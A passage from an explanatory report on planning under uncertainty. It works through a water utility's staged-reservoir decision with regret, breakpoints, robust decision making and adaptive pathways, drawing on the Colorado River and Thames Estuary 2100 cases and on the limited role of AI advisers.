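Retraining changes a model's parameters, so it is the only one of the usual updates that can directly change what the model learned from past data, but it needs data from the new conditions. ECMWF had several months of global weather data to retrain AIFS, while a utility gets one new inflow figure a year. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that long retraining could make time series foundation models worse, while models built for the task usually kept improving.

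Pretrained models may be most useful when local data are scarce, and *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) looked for the amount of data at which classical methods perform as well. Four simple properties of a series, including its length and noise, did not predict which kind of model would perform better. The utility therefore has to compare them on its own records, including some years after a known change. *Position* (2026), which criticizes universal time-series models, proposes a useful measure for this comparison, the number of observations a model needs after a break before its error returns to normal. With yearly data, a model that needs ten observations would take ten years to recover, so it is of little use.

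Search is faster than retraining and can reveal a change before it shows up in the data. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 language models dated reports of recent events. The reports improved the commercial models' forecasts of the direction of a series by 30% and of events by 25%. But when forecasting exact numbers, most of the models only matched time-series foundation models.

The search results also needed checking. Experts reviewed 500 items and found that unchecked search gave the right publication date for only 61% of them. Adding two AI checkers raised that to 81%. The search system explained why each event should affect the quantity in question, but the experts agreed with only 17% of those explanations. The utility should therefore ask its adviser for the source and date of each reported change, and have a hydrologist decide what it means for inflow.

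The third method is to put recent data in the prompt. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. In the University of Michigan study *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when the pattern changes partway through. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of 30 examples. One linear rule generated the first part of each sequence, and a different rule generated the rest.

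When the change happened, errors jumped to almost ten times the baseline in models that had not been given its date. These models recovered after several more examples, nearly matching the best possible method, which weights every possible date of change by how well it fits the data. Their forecasts were also less accurate before the change, because they already allowed for the possibility of one. Models given the date in advance avoided the large jump, although they still had to learn the new rule. Models given the date one step late caught up immediately.

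The researchers then gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of policy changes in Thai disease data from 1980 to 2021. This cut its error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before a change. The advantage faded afterwards, as new cases revealed the change anyway. Adding the dates of Federal Reserve announcements also reduced errors in forecasts of US interest rates and share prices.

This is encouraging for changes with a known date, such as when a new abstraction licence takes effect or the utility replaces a gauge. The utility should log these dates and include them with the data it gives the model. In the Thai experiment, though, every version of the model was also given the expected direction of the change, and the small transformers had trained on sequences that always contained a change. Neither test shows that a general language model will detect a change in climate from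 five dry years in its prompt without being told of the change.

### What learning can achieve while the world moves

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, calculate how much loss a changing world causes even the best learner. The learner chooses repectedly, sees noisy feedback after each choice and adjusts. The paper measures the learner's total extra loss compared with someone who knew the best choice every time. A variation budget, V, limits how much the losses from the possible choices can change in total over T rounds.

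For problems such as forecasting under squared error, the total extra error from having to learn grows over T rounds like log T if nothing changes, and like √(V × T) if conditions change by a total of V. These formulas omit constant factors, so they show only how the error grows, not its size. With V fixed at 1, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 reduces the extra error per round about fiftyfold in the stable world but only tenfold in the changing one. If V grows in proportion to T, because the world keeps changing at the same pace, the extra error per round never falls to zero under any method. One way to achieve the best rates is to restart the learning at regular intervals and discard what came before, using shorter intervals when the world changes faster.

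These results apply to decisions that someone makes many times, with feedback in between. The utility sets its reservoir releases, leakage targets and yearly forecasts this way, so it can learn from its mistakes. But it chooses the size of the dam only once, and the first good evidence that the dam is too small may arrive 20 years after construction, too late for a better forecast to change that choice. Monitoring can improve the storage decision only if the utility leaves part of it open and decides beforehand which observations, or signposts, would lead it to build more.

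## Choosing and revising a plan when probabilities cannot be trusted

One way to leave part of the storage decision open is to build the reservoir in stages. The utility would buy the whole site now, build a small dam on foundations that can carry a taller one, and raise it later if the river dries. Its engineers compare this plan with building nothing and with building the large dam now. For each plan they estimate the total cost to 2060, including damage from shortages, if average inflow stays at 100 units, falls to 85 or falls to 70. In millions of pounds, the costs are:

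| | Inflow stays at 100 | Falls to 85 | Falls to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Build in stages | 20 | 45 | 90 |
| Build large now | 80 | 80 | 80 |

### Expected cost and regret

The usual rule is to choose the plan with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of its costs weighted by the probability of each future. Suppose the adviser draws its probabilities from the past and gives the three futures 90%, 8% and 2%. The expected cost of building nothing is then:

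0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × 200 = 8.8

Building in stages comes to 23.4 and the large dam to 80, so building nothing is easily the best option by this calculation. But the result depends on the 8% and the 2%, and the utility's 60 years of records contain very little evidence about either.

Regret is how much more a choice costs in a given future than the best choice for that future would have cost. If inflow falls to 70, the best choice is the large dam, which costs 80. Building nothing costs 200 in that future, so its regret is 120.

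| | Stays at 100 | Falls to 85 | Falls to 70 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 15 | 120 | 120 |
| Build in stages | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Build large now | 80 | 35 | 0 | 80 |

The minimax regret rule selects the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, without using probabilities. Here, that plan is to build in stages. Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, a few years before he published the axioms that tie rational choice to probabilities.

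A more cautious rule is to choose the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. The worst-case costs are 200, 90 and 80, so the utility would build the large dam. It would then pay 60 more than under the staged plan if inflow stays at 100, but save 10 if inflow falls to 70. Few ratepayers would accept that trade unless they thought the worst future very likely.

### Replacing the forecast with a breakpoint

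Since expected cost and regret favour different plans, the utility needs to know how far the probabilities would have to move before staging also had the lower expected cost. Suppose the two dry futures are equally likely, each with probability p:

building nothing: 60p + 200p = 260p

building in stages: 20 × (1 − 2p) + 45p + 90p = 20 + 95p

The two plans cost the same on average when p is 20/165, or about 12%. Above that, staging is cheaper. Under this assumption, the large dam is never the cheapest option, even if inflow is certain to fall.

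The managers no longer need to estimate the probability of each dry future to the nearest percentage point, which nobody can do. They only need to judge whether it is above or below about one in eight. Two engineers who estimate it at 20% and 40% can stop arguing, because both would build in stages. If a third estimates it at 5%, the three can discuss why they differ, such as a climate projection that one of them distrusts.

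The dry futures may not be equally likely. If a is the probability of a fall to 85 and b the probability of a fall to 70, staging has the lower expected cost when:

35a + 130b > 20

A percentage point on the severe future counts nearly four times as much as one on the mild future, so the hydrologists should spend most of their time on the severe one.

Building nothing when staging would have been better also costs more than the reverse mistake. Suppose one hydrologist puts the chance that inflow falls at one in five and another puts it at four in five, and both divide that chance equally between the dry futures. On average, staging costs 3.5 more than building nothing if the first hydrologist is right, and 46 less if the second is right. A manager who cannot choose between them therefore has a good reason to build in stages.

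The breakpoint is only as reliable as the cost estimates used to calculate it. If building nothing cost 120 in the worst future instead of 200, the breakpoint would rise from 12% to about 24%. The utility should therefore recalculate it with the lowest and highest damage estimates its engineers would defend.

### Robust decision making

A table of three plans and three futures leaves out most of what could go wrong, because demand, energy prices, construction delays and water law also matter and can combine in thousands of ways. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems of this kind. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its purpose as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions that would make it fail, instead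 of agreeing on a forecast and then ranking the plans, as they would in conventional analysis.

Stakeholders first agree on what counts as success, for example water restrictions in no more than one year in 20 and bills that rise by no more than a tenth. They also list possible plans and the quantities they are unsure about, such as inflow, demand, prices and delays. Analysts then simulate each plan hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of these quantities each time, without anyone having to estimate how likely each combination is.

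Next, an algorithm searches the results for simple conditions that separate failures from successes. Suppose the staged plan fails in 150 of 1,000 futures. In 160 of the 1,000, average inflow is below 85 and raising the dam takes more than 12 years. The plan fails in 128 of those 160. These two conditions together describe 85% of the failures, and the plan fails in 80% of the futures that meet both. The managers now know that a drier river endangers this plan mainly when construction is also slow.

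The utility could therefore revise the plan by seeking planning permission for the taller dam now, so that raising it takes seven years, and then run the simulation again. The revised plan will also fail under some conditions, perhaps because bills rise too much, so the utility revises and tests it again. It stops when the conditions that still cause failure seem unlikely enough to accept, or too expensive to guard against. The utility needs to judge likelihood only at this stage, when it has a few specific conditions to consider.

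Analysts can use minimax regret to choose a plan, but not to work out how to improve it. In robust decision making, they often use regret too, but they usually look for a plan with low regret across many futures, so that one extreme case does not determine the choice.

### The Colorado River

Lempert (2018) describes an early study of this kind, in which analysts tested the Colorado River basin's existing management plan, and adaptive strategies assembled from hundreds of options, against 24,000 possible futures. They scored the results on 26 measures, including water supply, energy and recreation, and summarized the failures as four scenarios that policymakers could discuss.

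The US Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the river's largest dams, has since used a related method to prepare new operating rules, because the current ones expire at the end of 2026. Maven's Notebook (2025) reports that the new sets of possible river flows differ significantly from those behind the 2007 rules. The older analysis used the index sequential method, which makes futures by replaying the historical record from different starting years, so every year in those futures repeated one that had already happened.

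This time the Bureau of Reclamation assigned no probabilities to the river flows, on the grounds that scientists do not agree on how likely each one is. The bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that analysts judged each set of rules by how well it met its goals across a broad range of flows, and looked for the flows in which it was likely to fail. Callihan's *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* reports that they simulated each set with 400 sequences of river flow for the final version.

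The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations* reports in its final results several ways to strike a balance if conditions improve. In critically dry futures, however, even large and unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs. No plan was best overall, but the finding is still useful because negotiators can see from it that they may need measures not on the list in the driest futures.

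The analysis could not settle who should take less water. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports that the seven states sharing the river still had no deal when the draft appeared in January. It is too early to know whether the method led to better rules than a forecast would have.

A single utility can use the same approach. Uncertain Futures describes how RAND researchers tested the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California alongside nine adaptive strategies.

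### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory compares plans by how wrong a best estimate could be before each plan fails to meet a requirement. The plan that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

Suppose the utility's best estimate is that average inflow will stay at 100, and costs rise in straight lines between the figures in the table. The largest drop in inflow that each plan can tolerate is then:

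| Cost must not exceed | Build nothing | Build in stages | Build large now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5 units | 6 units | Fails at any inflow |
| 60 | 15 units | 20 units | Fails at any inflow |
| 80 | 17 units | 27 units | Any drop |

Each plan is the most robust for one of the three budgets. The method helps managers understand this trade-off, because someone who insists on a budget of 30 can see that no plan could then handle a much drier river.

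The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method explores the neighbourhood of an estimate that may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. A plan that survives a 15-unit error may still fail if the true error is 30. Defenders reply that no better estimate is available, and that knowing how much error a plan can tolerate is useful. The objection is less serious in the utility's example because only one quantity is uncertain, so a different estimate changes every plan's tolerance by the same amount and usually leaves the ranking unchanged. With several uncertain quantities, such as inflow, demand and construction time, a plan may look robust only because the estimate happens to be far from the conditions in which the plan fails. The utility should then search the whole range of futures, as robust decision making does.

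### Objections to choosing without probabilities

Someone has to choose which futures to simulate, and that choice can affect the results just as an assumed probability would. If average inflow in the simulated futures is spread evenly from 75 to 100, a plan that fails below 80 fails in 20% of them. If it is spread evenly from 60 to 100, the same plan fails in half. Some experts raised this problem on the Colorado River, telling Aspen Journalism that the flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change.

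The best reply is to report the condition under which a plan fails and leave out the count of failures. "Fails if average inflow is below 80" is true of both sets of futures. This remedy doesn't work for minimax regret, because one extreme future can determine which plan the rule picks. Suppose an engineer adds a future in which inflow falls to 55 units, where the staged plan would cost 190 and the large dam 90. The largest regret of staging becomes 100, and the rule now picks the large dam. Deciding whether to include that future requires a judgement about how likely it is.

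A follower of Savage would add that if the managers build in stages to keep the expected cost down, they implicitly believe that 35a + 130b is above 20. Stating the breakpoint lets them make that belief public without claiming more precision than they have.

Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which options are listed. Suppose a broker offers drought insurance that would leave the utility with a total cost of 150 if inflow stays at 100, 120 if it falls to 85, and nothing if it falls to 70. The insurance has a largest regret of 150, so the rule rejects it. But the lowest possible cost in the driest future is now zero, which raises the largest regret of staging to 90 while the large dam's stays at 80. The rule therefore switches from staging to the large dam because of an option it rejected. Expected cost does not have this flaw. A planner who uses regret should check whether the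 ranking changes when the rejected options are removed.

If the probabilities drawn from the past are right, staging costs £14.6 million more on average than building nothing. A utility that made 20 such choices would spend about £290 million extra, which might have done more good repairing leaks. For this one decision, the extra cost is easy to defend because it cannot exceed £20 million and it removes a possible regret of £120 million. The large dam is much harder to defend, because its expected cost is lower than that of staging only if the probability of a fall to 70 is at least 78%.

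### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

The staged reservoir is a simple adaptive pathway, a sequence of actions with conditions for moving from one to the next. The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to protect London and the estuary from the sea. The Environment Agency, England's flood authority, published it in 2012. The estuary's defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close against storm tides.

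The plan avoids betting on one forecast of sea level. It fixes how high each defence must eventually be and lets the dates move, as the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency builds the same walls sooner. Each action has a measurable threshold, listed in Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), and the agency must finish the work before the estuary reaches it:

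| Action | Threshold | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | Extreme water level at Southend above 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier | Extreme water level at the barrier above 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |

An extreme water level here is one with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year. According to Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, closures are limited to 50 because the barrier needs time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let the agency admit higher tides and close the gates less often.

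The agency checks its signposts every five years and updates the plan every ten. The 2021 check showed that the sea at Southend had risen by 3.6 mm a year since 1990, compared with 1.4 mm a year since 1911. This matched the plan's projections, so Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) found no reason to change the 2070 date for the barrier.

The Environment Agency did revise other parts of the timetable. Brand and Haigh simulated future barrier closures, including the effect of tidal cycles that last several years, and their results led the agency to bring the upstream deadline forward by 15 years. Two other revisions allowed more time for the work and had little to do with the sea. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, to leave time for planning and approval. For downstream defences,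 the agency now allows 10 to 15 years for planning instead of five.

The review also supported keeping options open. In 2012 the Environment Agency favoured two ways of upgrading or replacing the barrier. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the alternatives had moved much closer together, and its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now rates four options as very similar. If the agency had given up the others in 2012, it would have lost some that now look about as good. But until it chooses one, it needs rights to land for every option, in an estuary where land is scarce.

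The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August that officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than anticipated. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If construction took the full 30 years, the decision would be needed between 2020 and 2030, so waiting until 2040 could be too late. The officials also expected 50 closures a year by 2035, which is 15 years before the deadline for the upstream walls.

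A plan that monitored only sea level would have missed this, which is a good reason to monitor how heavily a system is used as well as what is straining it. But the number of closures depends partly on the operator's rules. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, Haigh expected the barrier to last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its forecasts and raised London's walls. Ending the river closures would lower the count even if the tides stayed the same, so the agency should track tidal closures separately.

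### When waiting costs more than it saves

The hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the Thames plan's "wait-and-see attitude" in the same article, noting that the first barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. The agency has replied that its roadmap could lead to a decision before 2040, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* Building the first barrier took only the last ten of those 31 years. A planner can therefore shorten the wait considerably by choosing a site, buying land and getting permission before anyone is sure the project is needed.

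The utility can put a value on such preparation. Suppose inflow drops to 85 and shortages then cost £3 million a year until a larger dam opens. Detecting the drop takes about five years. Without permission, the dam takes another 15 years to open, and the shortages cost £60 million in total. With permission already in place, the dam takes another five years, and they cost £30 million. Permission would therefore save £30 million if inflow dropped, so at a price of £3 million it is worth getting now if the chance of such a drop is above 10%.

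For the dam itself, let q be the probability that the utility will need it, K the money saved by not building an unnecessary dam, and D the extra damage if the dam is necessary but late. Waiting has the lower expected cost if:

(1 − q) × K > q × D

If K is 80 and D is 60, waiting is better until q reaches 57%. If D is 240 instead, waiting is better only until q reaches 25%. The formula assumes that waiting will reveal whether the dam is necessary. If the evidence will not arrive in time, the utility's only gain from waiting is that it pays later.

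A staged plan therefore needs signposts that give enough warning. The conditions in which a plan fails are a good place to look for them. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California ran its planning model through many thousands of cases to find indicators for a 25-year plan. For the utility, a short list might be:

| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
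|---|---|---|
| Average inflow over five years | Below 90 units | Start raising the dam |
| Applications to take water upstream | More than 5 units in total | Update the inflow forecast and start detailed design |
| Demand | Within 5 units of reliable supply | Start raising the dam, or limit new connections |
| Estimated time to raise the dam | More than ten years | Set the other triggers to act earlier |

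If the average is still 100, the first trigger has about a 1% chance of a false alarm at each five-yearly review, or about 7% over six reviews. If the average has been down at 85 for the whole five years, the trigger has an 87% chance of detecting the drop. The last row is based on the Thames case, where estimates of the time needed changed as much as anything else.

The utility should also decide in advance who will have the authority and money to respond. The staged plan costs 90 in the driest future only if the second stage is ready on time. If a funding dispute added more than 70 to that cost, the plan's largest regret would exceed the large dam's. A utility that doubts its future managers will act on a trigger has a reason to build more now.

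### What to ask an AI adviser

Recent work gives some support for using AI to explore possible futures, though little of it tests how well language models do this. According to Coyote Gulch (2025), the Bureau of Reclamation's team used AI to help test operating strategies for the Colorado River against a much wider range of flows than before. The team used it to find strategies that hold up in many futures, which does not require a forecast of the river's flow.

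In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They advise planners to use such forecasts to structure scenarios, set triggers for reassessment, and compare outcomes under different policies. One reason is that the dates are unstable. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a question about the same outcome could move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

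Language models drafted most of that RAND report, and people directed them, checked the facts and revised the text. Readers see only the corrected text, so the report is an example of AI-assisted scenario work but not a test of it. Some of its triggers would also be hard to use because planners could not easily observe them. One is that AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues accept that outsiders could infer this only from indirect signals, and that laboratories may be reluctant to share the figures.

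The utility's adviser can help with four tasks, each of which someone can check:

| Ask for | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More futures | How could we run short by 2060 if average inflow stays above 95? | Engineers remove the impossible ones and simulate the rest |
| Failure conditions | Which two conditions best separate the failures in these 1,000 runs? | Test the answer on new runs |
| Early signs | What would we see ten years before each failure, and who publishes it? | See whether the sign came first in similar cases elsewhere |
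| The case against the favoured plan | Why might building in stages cost more than building large now? | An engineer outside the project recalculates the costs |

The staff should write their own list of futures before they read the adviser's, so that the adviser's suggestions don't narrow their thinking. Asking several models may add little variety, because they share many errors. The utility should use the adviser's ideas about what could happen but estimate the size of each effect with a simulation, since models often revise a forecast in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

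The managers should not read success in 85% of the adviser's futures as an 85% chance of success. They should also not rely on a single forecast of inflow for 2060. If the adviser forecast an average inflow of 92 units and costs rose in straight lines as before, building nothing would cost about £32 million and building in stages about £33 million, so the utility would build nothing. But 92 is also the average of a 73% chance that inflow stays at 100 and a 27% chance that it falls to 70. With those odds, the expected cost is £53 million for building nothing and £39 million for building in stages.
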